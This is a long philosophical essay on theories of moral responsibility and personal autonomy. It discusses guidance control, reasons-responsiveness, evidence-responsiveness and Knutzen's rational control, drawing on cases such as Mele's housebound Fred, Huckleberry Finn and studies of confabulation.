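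Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, distinguishes two kinds of control. A person has *regulative control* if she really could have chosen and done otherwise. She has *guidance control* if her action comes from her own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. Frank has only guidance control, which Fischer thinks is all the control that responsibility requires. Fischer can therefore hold that people would be responsible even if the past and the laws of nature determined everything they did, whether or not they could then have done otherwise.

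The drawback of Fischer and Ravizza's test is that we have to decide what counts as the same mechanism before we can apply it. If a depressed woman stays at home, we might hold fixed her practical reasoning, or her practical reasoning *as her depression affects it*. She may respond to many more reasons in the first case than in the second, and it is tempting to choose the mechanism that gives the verdict we already wanted.

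Michael McKenna has defended an agent-based alternative, which assesses the responsiveness of the person herself while still judging her by what actually led to her action. This view is attractive partly because people, not parts of their psychology, recognise reasons and act on them. To deal with Frank's case, an agent-based theorist could say that Jerry changes Frank's surroundings without changing Frank, who remains as sensitive to Jimi's wishes as ever. This is plausible, but it also relies on imagining the case without Jerry. The agent-based theorist does not have to divide a person into mechanisms, but she still has to say which features of the person to hold fixed.

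### Making the mechanism one's own

A mechanism can respond to reasons and still seem to belong to someone else, for instance if a neurosurgeon secretly installed it. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require that the person has made the mechanism her own by "taking responsibility" for it. According to Fischer, she must see that her choices have effects in the world, accept that she is a fair target of the reactive attitudes because of how she makes those choices, and appropriately base this view of herself on the evidence. People usually come to meet these conditions gradually, during their moral education.

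According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer uses ownership to explain why someone is not responsible for what a manipulator directly and immediately makes him do. But Fischer thinks a person can be responsible if the manipulator acted only at the start of that person's life, as would be the case if God had designed the person to act in a certain way.

Some philosophers doubt that a mechanism's history matters. Fischer and Ravizza's *Replies* (2000) discusses a case of Michael Bratman's in which a neurosurgeon gives him new desires without his consent, and these desires are highly responsive to reasons. Bratman thinks, much as Wolf would, that we can criticise the surgeon and still believe she has produced a responsible agent.

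Fischer and Ravizza argue that history matters to responsibility by pointing to people who are too drunk to respond to reasons. Two people may be equally out of control, but we blame only the one who is responsible for getting drunk. Bratman replies that this shows only that history matters when responsiveness is missing. Fischer and Ravizza grant that their argument is not decisive, but they think it would be odd if history mattered only in those cases. That doesn't seem so odd, because when someone has lost an ability, we have a special reason to ask whether she is to blame for losing it.

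Alfred Mele objects to the requirement that responsible people see themselves as fair targets. His character Phil is convinced that determinism is true and that moral responsibility is only a useful myth. Phil still cares about other people and acts accordingly, but he sincerely denies that anyone could justifiably resent him. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, he is therefore not responsible for anything he does. In *Replies* they defend this result, comparing Phil to a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken and so becomes passive about where his boat goes. The comparison is weak, because Phil knows that he can control what he does. Fischer later says that he might drop the requirement. Ownership would then depend on whether a person sees, on good evidence, that her choices make a difference.

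### The man who would leave home only for a fire

The moderate standard requires only one possible situation in which the person would act on a sufficient reason. Fischer and Ravizza think this is enough because reactivity is "all of a piece". They claim that if a mechanism can react to *any* reason to do otherwise, it can react to all of them. Recognising a reason depends on what the reason is, and someone may understand prices but not promises. But once she has recognised that a reason is sufficient, she only has to choose accordingly, and Fischer and Ravizza regard this as a general capacity, which she has if she can do it once.

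This claim matters for the thief who understands that she is wronging the shopkeeper but would stop only for a policeman. If reactivity is all of a piece, she is also able to stop for the shopkeeper's sake, although she never does. If it isn't, the theory may hold her responsible for ignoring a reason she could not act on. Todd and Tognazzini report that many commentators have criticised the claim.

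Mele's example of Fred challenges Fischer and Ravizza's standard. Fred's fear of going out is so strong that he hasn't left his house in ten years, despite his family's pleas and offers of incentives. He misses his daughter's wedding. But he fears fire even more, so if the house had been on fire that day, he would have run out and gone on to the wedding. Fred recognises that the wedding is a reason to leave, and in at least one possible situation he would act on a sufficient reason to leave. He therefore seems to meet the standard, but Mele doubts that he is responsible for staying at home.

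Fischer and Ravizza accept that Fred meets it. They assume that he isn't responsible for having the phobia, and they distinguish being responsible for an action from being blameworthy, since people can be responsible for morally neutral acts. They would not be inclined to blame Fred, but they want to distinguish him from someone whose urges are truly irresistible or whose brain is controlled by someone else. They also maintain that reactivity is all of a piece, and so hold that Fred's mechanism can respond even to the wedding.

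They are right that Fred differs from a marionette. But his flight from a fire shows only that he fears fire more than going out. It is poor evidence that he could leave for his daughter's sake, when ten years of trying suggest that he cannot. Separating responsibility from blame doesn't help much either. If we want to know whether it is fair to hold Fred's absence against him, and it isn't, then what matters is why it is unfair.

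Fischer later says he could accept a stronger reactivity condition without giving up the rest of the theory. He suggests there might be "spheres of responsiveness", with reactions in the outer spheres counting for too little to make someone responsible, but he doesn't say where the borders lie. According to Coates and Swenson, McKenna proposes that the person should react to sufficient reasons in more than one possible situation, though not in as broad a pattern as receptivity requires.

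Coates and Swenson treat responsiveness to reasons as a matter of degree. In their example, Marcia, who is seriously depressed but not incapacitated, fails to collect a friend from the airport because she can hardly get off the couch. Thomas fails to collect his friend because he is watching a favourite film that he has seen many times. Marcia would leave her flat for a million dollars, or if it caught fire, so she passes the minimum test and bears some responsibility, but she is less to blame than Thomas. Coates and Swenson explain this by asking how different the world would have to be for each of them to act on a sufficient reason to go. The smaller the difference, the more reactive the person is and the more responsible for staying.

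This is a better way to think about Fred, since it lets us say that his responsibility is very slight. But we have to measure the difference between possible situations by the strength of the incentive he needs, not by how near that incentive came to existing. Suppose a faulty heater almost set fire to Fred's house on the day of the wedding. A world in which he leaves is then very close to the actual one, but the faulty heater gives him no more control over himself.

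### Competence and a fair chance to use it

In *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, Brink and Nelkin (2013) draw on criminal law as well as moral philosophy to examine accountability in Watson's sense. They require normative competence, which they divide, much as Wolf divides the ability she requires, into a cognitive capacity to recognise what one ought to do and a volitional capacity to do it.

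These parts correspond roughly to receptivity and reactivity, but Brink and Nelkin treat them as equally important. If they are right, it is hard to justify requiring an agent to recognize reasons in a regular pattern but to act on them in only one possible case. Someone who sees every reason but can hardly ever act on one seems as badly placed as someone who cannot see the reasons at all. That would explain why blaming Fred is unfair, without claiming that he could have gone to the wedding.

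They add a separate requirement of situational control, which they think moral philosophers tend to overlook. A bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint can be as competent as anyone. She understands that the money belongs to other people, and she would ordinarily refuse to give it away. Her excuse lies in her situation, so a theory based only on her abilities would not account for it.

Brink and Nelkin justify both requirements on grounds of fairness. Blame and punishment presuppose that a person had a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing, and she lacks one if she is incompetent or if her circumstances leave her no reasonable alternative. This explains why the two requirements belong together, whereas Fischer and Ravizza's conditions can seem designed to handle particular examples.

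Joe's case is awkward for this view because Max's device left him, in one sense, no opportunity to avoid pushing the child. Someone who wants to blame Joe can reply that the device never interfered, so he had as good a chance as anyone to make up his own mind. But she then needs to explain why a fair opportunity to *decide* well is enough to justify blaming him, when deciding well would not have saved the child.

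Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, argues that Brink's version of the principle cannot explain why it matters morally whether someone knows she is doing wrong. A person may have every ability she needs and be under no pressure from her situation, yet still not realise that her action is wrong. If competence and opportunity are all that matter, she seems as culpable as someone who knew. Brink could say that she had a fair chance to find out, but this would show only that we may blame her, not that we should blame her as much as someone who knew.

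## What changes when the standard moves from blame to personal autonomy?

Fischer and Ravizza designed the moderate standard for judging whether someone is responsible for a particular act, such as stealing a coat. Weimer thinks it might also be the basis for a condition of personal autonomy, but only after three large changes.

One change is in which reasons matter. Governing a life involves commitments that last for years, such as a career, a marriage or a habit, and Weimer asks whether a person can respond to reasons to reconsider them. Someone could be bad at this while responding well to other reasons. A shopkeeper might make sensible daily decisions about stock and prices, yet be unable to see that he no longer has any good reason to keep a shop.

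The range of reasons a person must respond to also narrows. Nobody can respond to every reason for changing course, and Weimer requires a response only to available evidence that the person did not anticipate. He mentions Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would make him want to steer towards them. When Odysseus hears the song, he does not need to rethink his plan, because he made it with the song in mind.

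The last change is to reactivity. The moderate standard requires only one possible situation in which the person would act on a sufficient reason. Weimer allows that this may be enough for moral responsibility. But a woman who sees that she ought to change some part of her life and cannot do so is "stuck with" her attitudes and "victimized by" them, in phrases Weimer takes from Mele. Fred, who would leave his house only for a fire, is in this position. Whether or not we blame him for missing his daughter's wedding, he does not govern the part of his life controlled by his phobia.

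### Evidence that calls for a rethink

With these changes, the moderate standard would closely resemble a condition that Richard Arneson proposed in 1994, so Weimer starts from Arneson instead. Niker, Felsen and colleagues report in *Autonomy, Evidence-Responsiveness, and the Ethics of Influence* that, for Arneson, a person who lives autonomously decides on a plan of life through critical reflection and, while carrying it out, remains disposed to review it if unanticipated evidence shows that she should. This leaves open, among other things, which evidence shows that a review is due and how well she must be able to act on the result.

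Blöser, Schöpf and Willaschek, in *Autonomy, Experience, and Reflection. On a Neglected Aspect of Personal Autonomy* (2010), imagine Pat, a loving 70-year-old grandfather who is convinced that children flourish only if their parents are married. His son has had children out of wedlock, and they are flourishing in a stable home. Pat formed his conviction authentically half a century ago. He can still reflect on it in light of his other values, and it is consistent with them, but he cannot reconsider it in light of what he sees at his son's house. Pat counts as autonomous on both endorsement and historical accounts, but Blöser and colleagues think both accounts miss something.

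They describe what Pat lacks as responsiveness to *experience*. Niker and colleagues prefer Weimer's word, "evidence", because it also covers what we learn from other people. This is an improvement, since most patients learn about the risk of a stroke from a doctor rather than from experience.

Weimer agrees that Pat lacks something, but he thinks the account covers too little. On his reading, it requires a person to be able to reconsider a value when experience disproves something the value led her to expect, but other evidence can also give her reason to reconsider. Suppose a woman who is committed to living near her parents hears of a job in another city that would suit her perfectly. Her commitment never led her to expect no such job to exist, but she still has a reason to think again. Weimer also doubts Blöser and colleagues' suggestion that evidence confirming a person's expectations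 needs to prompt a review. If Pat's grandchildren had been miserable, he would have had no new reason to question his views on marriage.

Rocha's rival proposal centers on the person's own standards of welfare. When she is failing to meet them, she must notice this and find a way to be happy anyway. Weimer objects that the person could do this by ignoring the evidence, which hardly seems autonomous. She might also meet all her standards but be unable to see that they need review.

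Weimer's own condition requires an ability and a disposition to use it when circumstances call for it. A person need not consciously watch for surprises, and she can meet the condition without ever changing her mind, because the relevant evidence might never turn up. What counts as available to her depends on a minimally adequate ability to find things out. Weimer judges this ability as a whole, so a blind person who gets information in other ways can have it. He admits he has not defined "minimally adequate" exactly. The condition would count few people as autonomous if the standard were too high, and would include people who plainly lack this kind of autonomy if it were too low.

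Niker and colleagues sketch how a brain might do this kind of updating. In their model, evidence gradually pushes a decision away from its starting point until it reaches one of several boundaries, each representing an option. A person's existing attitudes affect how far away each boundary is. Pat begins almost at the boundary for rejecting his son's way of life, so that boundary would have to move before any evidence could lead him to accept it. Niker and colleagues present this work as preliminary. The model helps distinguish a person who needs a lot of evidence from one whom no evidence could move, but it cannot establish how much evidence a person *ought* to need.

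### Barbara and Pluzu

Weimer's main example is Barbara, who decides to experiment with a drug called Pluzu and expects her husband to do more of the housework and childcare. But her husband starts taking Pluzu too, and the children suffer from neglect. The signs are in front of her, but she doesn't form the beliefs they would normally prompt. She regularly reflects on her desire for the drug and how she came to have it, and she keeps reaffirming her decision. She would be able to stop if she ever concluded that she ought to.

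In a second version, Barbara notices what has happened to her husband and children and sees that she needs to reconsider. She thinks it through rationally and decides to carry on.

Both Barbaras take the same drug, endorse their desire for it and came to want it in the same way, so endorsement and historical accounts can't easily distinguish them. Weimer thinks only the second has the kind of autonomy that consists in responding to evidence. The first Barbara decided to take Pluzu while her husband looked after the children, and she has never decided to take it while nobody does. When she reaffirms her plan, she does so for circumstances that no longer exist. This answers the objection that she is merely ignorant of her situation and still governs herself.

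The second Barbara's choice may well be worse, since she knows her children are suffering. Weimer accepts that if autonomy bears on responsibility, she is more blameworthy than the first. He also thinks paternalistic interference would be less objectionable in the first Barbara's case. So he is not tacitly making good behaviour a condition of autonomy.

Weimer applies the same idea to medicine. If a patient chose a treatment autonomously but can no longer recognise available evidence that she should reconsider it, then on his view she is no longer autonomous with respect to her desire to continue. So an obedient patient can fail the condition as well as a defiant one. A woman who has taken an anticoagulant for years, and would be unable to take in the news that she no longer needs it, has the same defect as a woman who cannot take in the news that she needs it.

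### More rational control, more autonomy

Weimer offers one condition that a complete theory of autonomy should include, whereas Knutzen builds his whole theory around rational control, which he explains as responsiveness to reasons. He holds that, other things equal, the more rational control a person has, the more autonomous she is. Following Brink and Nelkin, he distinguishes a person's fairly stable competence from what she can do in a particular situation.

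The formula makes autonomy a matter of degree, but sometimes we need a yes or a no, such as when deciding whether to leave someone alone. Knutzen therefore adds a threshold. A person is autonomous "full-stop" if she has enough rational control, and he thinks it plausible that below some level she isn't autonomous at all. People above the threshold are autonomous to different degrees, but they all qualify for strong protection, so someone with excellent judgement has no greater right to refuse medication than someone with adequate judgement.

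With any threshold, two people who are almost alike can receive very different treatment. That is tolerable when the threshold is easy to identify, as with a minimum age for voting. It is more worrying here, because nobody can measure rational control precisely and Knutzen does not say how much is enough. The formula can help us compare two people, but we can't use it to determine whether either has reached the threshold.

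A theory of moral responsibility can concentrate on moral reasons, but Knutzen's account of autonomy also counts prudential reasons (those concerning a person's own good), epistemic reasons (reasons for belief), and perhaps aesthetic reasons.

Moral reasons are the most contentious item on this list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry holds that people can govern themselves without being able to appreciate the difference between right and wrong. Knutzen could accept this for some purposes. If a woman's choice affects almost nobody else, as when she stops taking her medicine, her understanding of her own good and of the evidence seems to matter much more than her understanding of morality.

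We can call a person autonomous, or just one of her actions or attitudes. Knutzen's formula is about persons, but he thinks a person's autonomy depends on her rational control over what she does, believes and feels. He compares this to rationality, since a person couldn't be rational if none of her actions and attitudes were.

This approach differs most from endorsement accounts in how it treats beliefs. It makes some sense to say that a smoker endorses his desire for a cigarette, but it is unclear what it would mean for him to endorse his belief that it is raining, or why that should make the belief autonomous. Knutzen says that a person believes autonomously if her belief is sensitive to the evidence. He can therefore explain autonomous beliefs and choices in the same way, which is an advantage over theories that need a separate account of each.

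Rational control over a choice also requires options. Knutzen imagines Reza, who loves the cello but can't afford lessons and has no time to practise, and Ashraf, who has plenty of money and time but not much interest. Neither ends up playing well, but only Reza lacks the option. Rational control over attitudes doesn't require options. In an example from Raz, a woman on an island spends every waking moment trying to outwit a hungry beast. She isn't living an autonomous life, but her beliefs and her fear may respond perfectly to the reasons she has.

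### When the evidence is misleading

Responsiveness to reasons could mean responding to fact-relative reasons, which depend on how things really are, or to evidence-relative reasons, which depend on what a person's evidence indicates. Knutzen gives the example of a doctor choosing between two drugs. If she ignores her evidence against one drug and prescribes it, she is negligent, even if it turns out to be the better one. But a colleague who knows more could truthfully tell a careful doctor, "I know you think you ought to prescribe this one, but you really ought to prescribe the other."

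An investment company deceives Connie, and King George's staff mislead him. Both reason well from the evidence they have, without wishful thinking or erratic decisions. Knutzen says that their *beliefs* are fully autonomous. But the facts give Connie strong reasons not to buy the investment plan, and she has no way to respond to those reasons.

Knutzen counts both the evidence and the facts as reasons, and says that Connie is partly autonomous. He finds it incredible that she and King George are perfectly autonomous, as they would be if only evidence mattered, because people who deliberate want to get things right. But if only the facts mattered, Connie would get no credit for reasoning well. If a double of Connie, with exactly the same thoughts but dealing with an honest company, is fully autonomous, it is hard to believe that Connie has no autonomy at all. Knutzen accepts the odd result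 that a person can autonomously hold a belief that makes her less autonomous overall.

This seems right, and Brink and Nelkin's distinction helps to explain it. Connie is as competent at judging investments as she ever was, but the company has deprived her of the chance to use that competence on this decision. The patient who denies her risk of a stroke, by contrast, was given good evidence by her cardiologist, but her belief doesn't respond to it.

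Knutzen also discusses Benson's case of a woman whose husband, a physician, tells her that her excitability and active imagination are signs of mental illness. The accepted science of the day supports him, so she has good reason to believe him, and she ends up isolated and disoriented. Responding to evidence makes people harder to manipulate, but it does not protect her in this case.

Connie and King George would meet Weimer's condition, provided that nothing available to them reveals the deception. Weimer claims only that evidence-responsiveness is one necessary part of autonomy, so this is no objection to his view. But his condition cannot explain what is wrong in their cases, so a complete theory needs something else that can.

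Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, argues that false beliefs and ignorance don't reduce autonomy. His example is Seamus, who grew up in Scotland and believes that raccoons are about the size of chipmunks. When Seamus first sees ordinary raccoons in America, he calls the police to report monsters. Taylor says that whether Seamus directed his own action depends on facts about Seamus. The size of raccoons makes his belief false, but it can't settle whether he is autonomous.

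Taylor thinks that deception can undermine autonomy. If a doctor lies about a drug's side effects to get her patient to take it, she is directing his decision. If she sincerely believes the same false statement, the patient directs his own decision and is fully autonomous. His *consent* may still be defective, because Taylor thinks consent requires more information than autonomy does. On this view, Connie lacks autonomy only because the company is steering her. If the salesman had believed his own figures, her choice would have been autonomous.

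The raccoon argument overlooks that whether a belief is true depends on how the believer relates to the world, so it is partly a fact about Seamus. Taylor himself lets a patient's autonomy depend on his doctor's state of mind, which is also outside the patient. He can reply that a lying doctor takes over the patient's decision and raccoons don't. That is true, but it shows that Taylor is asking whether anyone else is in charge of the decision, while Knutzen is asking how much control the person has over it. An accident can deprive someone of control without putting anyone else in charge.

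Taylor has a better example in some Canadian campaigners against paying blood plasma donors. He argues that their beliefs about the effects of payment are false. But they set goals, plan how to reach them and carry out their plans, so it would be strange to deny that they act autonomously. Knutzen can agree that they are well above the threshold and have a full claim to respect. He would add only that, if Taylor is right about plasma, they have less control over what they achieve than they think.

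### Randy on the couch

Knutzen's character Randy is in his thirties and plays video games all day, although he judges that he ought to do something more valuable with his time. He can see what would be worth doing, is able to do it, and has plenty of good options.

Randy has the ability to respond to reasons but does not use it well. Knutzen adopts Green's distinction between being autonomous as a responsible agent and having autonomy as a virtue, and says that Randy has only the first kind of autonomy.

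Randy's friends may try to talk him off the couch, but going further is much harder to justify because he is a responsible agent. He earns esteem by making good use of his ability to respond to reasons. His friends can encourage this only indirectly, for example by finding him an interesting job. They can't make good choices for him, because a life that someone else arranged would not be his achievement.

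Randy's case also shows a difference between Knutzen and Weimer. Weimer says that someone who has the abilities but isn't disposed to use them when needed is not properly responsive to evidence, so a person might fall short through laziness alone. If people's claim to be left alone depended on this condition, they could lose it by being careless about their own lives, and only those with good habits of mind would be safe from interference. It therefore seems better to base the protection on ability and treat the disposition as part of the ideal.

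This solution depends on being able to tell people who won't act from people who can't. Knutzen stipulates that Randy could get up. But in real life, if a man has thought for ten years that he ought to get up and has never done so, we might suspect that he is more like Marcia, who is too depressed to drive to the airport, than like Thomas, who prefers to finish his film.

### When reasons leave the choice open

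Personal autonomy seems to involve something more creative than following reasons. Much of life feels improvised, and few people believe that only one career or one friend is right for them. If autonomy consists in responding to reasons, it is not obvious how to explain this freedom.

One answer, which Knutzen attributes to Ruth Chang, is that we discover some reasons and create others by an act of will. Knutzen thinks there is a simpler answer, which is that reasons often permit several options, much as some duties, according to Kant, leave a "playroom" for free choice. A range of lives may be good for a person, combining different things worth having, with no single life that is best.

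Knutzen distinguishes three kinds of situation. A situation is rationally demanding if there are overwhelming reasons for one option, rationally suggestive if the reasons slightly favour one, and rationally optional if the reasons are balanced or if we cannot compare the options precisely enough to rank them. In optional situations a person has what Knutzen calls elective control, the freedom to settle the matter as she likes.

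Elective control still depends on responding to reasons, because a person must be able to recognise whether her reasons require one option or permit several. If she treats a required option as optional, she has made a mistake, however free she feels. A cardiologist would make the opposite mistake if he believed that his patient's reasons required her to take the tablets when they permitted her to stop.

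How often people have elective control depends on what is valuable. If there is only one ultimate value and reason always requires us to produce as much of it as possible, then choices are almost never optional. Knutzen believes there are many values, which we can compare only to a limited extent, so he thinks optional choices are common. Someone who disagrees can still accept his formula, but will think it leaves much less room for improvisation.

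This matters for the patient who accepts her risk of a stroke but hates her treatment. If her risk and her dislike are too different to rank, she is free to choose either way, and nobody can correct her. If the risk clearly outweighs her dislike, she has chosen badly, but her choice can still deserve protection. The table leaves out the woman who gives no reasons because she could meet or fail any of these standards.

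| Standard | She denies the risk | She accepts the risk but hates the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Weimer's evidence-responsiveness | She lacks this kind of autonomy if she is unable, or not disposed, to reconsider when the medical evidence calls for it. | She has it if she would reconsider when something new happened, such as a minor stroke, and could go back to the tablets. |
| Responding to the evidence and to the facts | She responds to neither, since the evidence is good and the risk is real. | She responds to both, although she may give the risk too little weight. |
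| Knutzen's threshold for protection | She reaches it if she has enough ability to respond to the reasons, even though she is not using it well. | She very probably reaches it, even if she is choosing badly. |
| Knutzen's ideal of using the ability well | She falls short, because she has missed a strong reason. | She meets it if her reasons really do permit her to stop. |
| Elective control | She may think the choice is open only because she has overlooked the risk. | She has it if the reasons on each side are balanced or impossible to rank. |

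## Must an autonomous person deliberate or be able to state reasons?

The patient who wants to stop her anticoagulant and gives no reason may be keeping her reasons to herself. But she may also have none that she could put into words, and she may never have thought the matter over. If autonomy consists in responding to reasons, it can seem to follow that she isn't autonomous. Critics take such results as a sign that reasons-responsiveness accounts over-intellectualize autonomy. They argue that autonomy cannot require the thinking that these accounts seem to require, because many people who plainly run their own lives do little of it or do it badly.

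How strong the objection is depends on what an account actually demands.

- It may demand conscious deliberation, so that a person has to think a choice over before she makes it. A nurse who catches a falling patient does nothing of the kind.
- It may demand articulate justification, so that she has to be able to say what counts in favour of her choice. A widower who refuses to sell his house may manage only "it wouldn't feel right".
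- It may demand a high level of reasoning skill. Plenty of people who cannot follow an argument about probabilities are good judges of whom to trust and what work suits them.

Deliberating and being able to state one's reasons don't always go together. A chess player with seconds left on the clock moves without deliberating but can often explain the move afterwards. A student can deliberate for months about a career and still be unable to say why they chose it.

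### Acting well without knowing why

The best-known case is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, as Arpaly reads him in *Moral Worth* (2002). Huck is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery, but he believes, like everyone he knows, that this amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, but finds none and decides to go through with it. When the chance comes, he can't. He concludes that he is weak-willed and might as well stay a bad boy.

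The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thinks that Huck is merely soft-hearted, which would make his good deed something of an accident. Arpaly thinks instead that Huck has constantly noticed on the raft, without ever thinking about it, that Jim is a person much like himself. This is a good reason not to hand Jim over, and it is what stops Huck, although he doesn't know it. Metapsychology's review of Arpaly's book *Unprincipled Virtue* adds that Huck probably couldn't state this reason and might even deny it, so he fails the demand for articulate justification. He does deliberate, but he reaches the wrong conclusion, and Arpaly describes him as not very good at abstract thought.

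Another of Arpaly's characters, Emily, is a graduate student who thinks that she ought to finish her doctorate in chemistry. She becomes restless and unhappy because of facts that count against staying, such as the poor fit between her talents and the work, and she leaves against her own best judgement. *acting rationally* (2019), a commentary on the case, points out that Emily quits rationally even though she never deliberated about quitting. It also draws the practical lesson that someone who still feels dissatisfied with a conclusion they have reached may have left out a good reason.

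In a later paper, *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*, Arpaly argues that a person can act for a good reason against their own moral judgment without being driven by strong feeling. Her example is Ted, who believes that drinking is immoral. He sees that a friend in a crisis would find it easier to talk over a drink, so he buys her one, though he believes that doing so is wrong. He doesn't agonise, and he isn't in the grip of any emotion.

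Arpaly asks whether people deserve moral praise, and someone might praise Huck without thinking that he governs himself. There is some reason to doubt that he does. Fischer and Ravizza define receptivity as recognising that a reason is *sufficient*, and Huck thinks he has stronger reasons to turn Jim in. Silverstein's *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* describes normative self-governance as the capacity to identify reasons and respond to them *as* reasons. Huck responds to Jim's humanity, but he doesn't see it as a reason to break the law.

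A defender of responsiveness accounts could loosen the definition of recognition, so that a person recognises a reason if she takes in the relevant fact and it moves her in the right direction. Huck and Emily would then count as recognising their reasons. This seems right for Emily, whose decision suits her life better than her official plan did. Huck's understanding is more fragile. Late in the novel, he goes along with Tom Sawyer's game of rescuing Jim, which keeps Jim locked up for much longer than necessary. A boy who had worked out what he owed to Jim might have stopped it.

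However, explicit understanding can also be fragile. Arpaly imagines two good people, Diana and Deirdre, and a clever teacher who convinces them both that morality requires something they have always rightly refused to do. Diana, who is moved by the thought of doing what is right, starts doing it. Deirdre, who is moved by the particular things that make actions right, such as other people's wellbeing, still refuses. Although she cannot answer the teacher's argument, she is better protected against it than Diana is.

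### Skill, feeling and valuing

Peter Railton has made a similar case about skill. Fluent drivers, speakers and hosts adjust to what is happening around them without consulting any principle, and their adjustments are often better than anything they could have planned. Deliberation depends on the same kind of fluency, since a person has to notice which considerations are worth thinking about and when to stop. Railton, like Arpaly and her co-author Timothy Schroeder, also gives a regress argument. People deliberate for reasons, so if acting for a reason always required deliberating first, nobody could ever begin. This refutes the claim that every such action needs prior deliberation, but not the weaker claim that a person must be *able* to deliberate.

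Diana Meyers treats autonomy as a competency made up of many skills, including imagination, memory and sensitivity to one's own feelings as well as analysis. Suppose a man offered a promotion imagines an ordinary Tuesday in the new job and feels dread. He may learn more from this than from a list of pros and cons, and he would exercise less control over his life if he ignored the feeling.

The hardest cases concern people who have lost much of their ability to reason. Ronald Dworkin argued that respecting the autonomy of a person with advanced dementia means following the wishes she had before she became ill. Jaworska's *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) replies that some people with Alzheimer's disease still have what Dworkin called critical interests, which concern what they think important and not just what they find pleasant. According to *Who decides now?* (2025), an article on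 dementia care in the newspaper The Justice, Jaworska holds that a person who can still value things does not also need to grasp her life as a whole.

A retired teacher might be unable to remember yesterday or plan for next week, but still get upset whenever the staff of her care home speak harshly to another resident, and try to comfort that resident. Her concern for kindness is steady and has a clear object, so it seems different from a passing wish for a biscuit. Hirsch (2023) suggests that patients in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease usually don't meet the standard requirements for autonomy, but that some of them are capable of "pre-forms" of it, which express what is important to them and differ from mere desires.

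On a responsiveness account, the teacher may govern part of her life and not the rest, because she responds well to reasons of kindness and badly to reasons that depend on remembering what a doctor told her. But her case is awkward for Knutzen's argument that valuing things commits people to getting their values right. The kind of valuing he means includes being ready, at least in principle, to defend one's belief that the thing is valuable. He contrasts this with how dogs and young children care, which shows in patterns of emotion. The teacher falls somewhere in between, since she may well believe that kindness matters but be unable to defend the belief.

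### Explanations made up afterwards

People can also state reasons that had nothing to do with what they did, which psychologists call confabulation. In an experiment that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005, 120 participants chose the more attractive face from each of a series of pairs of photographs of women. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but in three of the fifteen trials he used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Participants noticed at once in only 13 per cent of these trials, and in no more than 26 per cent even counting later suspicions. Many explained the choice they had not made, sometimes by mentioning features that only the wrong face had.

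The same research group later found a similar effect with moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) gave people a questionnaire that secretly reversed two of their answers, and 69 per cent missed at least one of the reversals. Participants often argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

These results count against treating a fluent explanation as proof that a person chose for the reasons she gives. They are weaker evidence that she chose for no reason. A participant might have picked the first face because of its smile and then failed to notice the switch. When two faces are about equally attractive, her reasons permit either choice, so what led her to pick one over the other matters little for her autonomy.

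John Doris goes further in *Talking to Our Selves* (2015), arguing against the view that people exercise agency by reflecting accurately on themselves and acting on the result. He argues that our actions often have causes we would not count as reasons if we knew about them, and that we can seldom rule this out in a given case. On his own account, people exercise agency by expressing their values, often with the help of other people and of explanations that aren't strictly accurate.

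Arpaly's cases suggest that unreflective processes sometimes track reasons better than reflection does. Doris raises a different challenge, with evidence suggesting that these processes sometimes respond to factors that give no reason for the choice. This would be a problem for any responsiveness account, including those that require no reflection. The best answer is that responsiveness comes in degrees. A person can be influenced by something irrelevant and still be quite sensitive to reasons, provided that they would have chosen differently if something important had been at stake.

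The research on moral dumbfounding is harder to interpret. Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed 30 students in a 2000 study that circulated widely without appearing in a journal. In one of their stories, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, in secret, with contraception and without regret. The interviewer challenged every reason the students gave for calling this wrong, and many students gave up their reasons but still judged it wrong.

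Edward Royzman and colleagues objected in 2015 that many people do not believe the story's assurance that nobody was harmed. If so, those people have a good reason for their verdict. Cillian McHugh and colleagues, who had reproduced the effect in 2017, replied in a later paper that agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire doesn't show that one's judgement rests on it. They excluded only participants who had both agreed with the reason and mentioned it unprompted, and still found people who kept their verdict while admitting they had no reason for it.

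A dumbfounded student could be responding to real dangers of incest that she cannot call to mind under questioning. She could also be repeating a taboo that she would have absorbed just as easily if it had been pointless. Her answers in the interview don't show which is true, because she would say the same thing in either case.

### Telling a silent response from luck or conditioning

Knutzen's version of responsiveness mostly avoids the over-intellectualization objection. He describes practical reason as a sensitivity to reasons that is "only sometimes reflective", and he thinks many kinds of psychological mechanism, including emotions and habits, can provide it. A shopkeeper's uneasiness about a supplier counts as responding to reasons if it comes from signs of dishonesty and would fade if those signs turned out to be innocent.

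But this seems to make responsiveness too easy to achieve. Knutzen says that, in one modest sense, practical reason "aims" at tracking reasons much as a clock aims to tell the time. A clock does not govern itself, however. Knutzen adds that a person, unlike a clock, cares whether she gets things right. Even so, we need some way to distinguish a person who silently responds to a reason from one who does what the reason supports by luck.

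A person can reliably act well without responding to the reasons that make the action right. Kant described a grocer who charges fair prices because honesty is good for business, and Arpaly imagines him in a world where the profit motive always leads to fair prices. It would still be an accident that he acts well, because the fairness of the price is no part of his motive. So we have to ask which feature of the situation a person is responding to, as well as how often she gets it right.

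We can sometimes find out which feature of a situation a person is responding to by imagining the features separately. Suppose a second student, Emma, leaves the same doctoral programme as Emily because the dark winters make her miserable, but wrongly blames chemistry. If the department gave both of them work that suited their talents, Emily would cheer up and Emma wouldn't. Both were right to leave because the programme was wrong for them, but only Emily was responding to that fact. Similarly, if Huck's reluctance came from an instinctive tenderness towards anything with big eyes, he wouldn't feel it about a runaway with small eyes.

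This method also helps identify conditioning, which can itself track reasons up to a point. Someone who falls ill after eating oysters will probably find them disgusting afterwards, which is useful if the oysters were bad. But if she learns that she had flu and the oysters were fine, the disgust is likely to remain. We can tell that it is mere conditioning because it doesn't respond to the discovery. Weimer's evidence-responsiveness condition would rule it out for the same reason.

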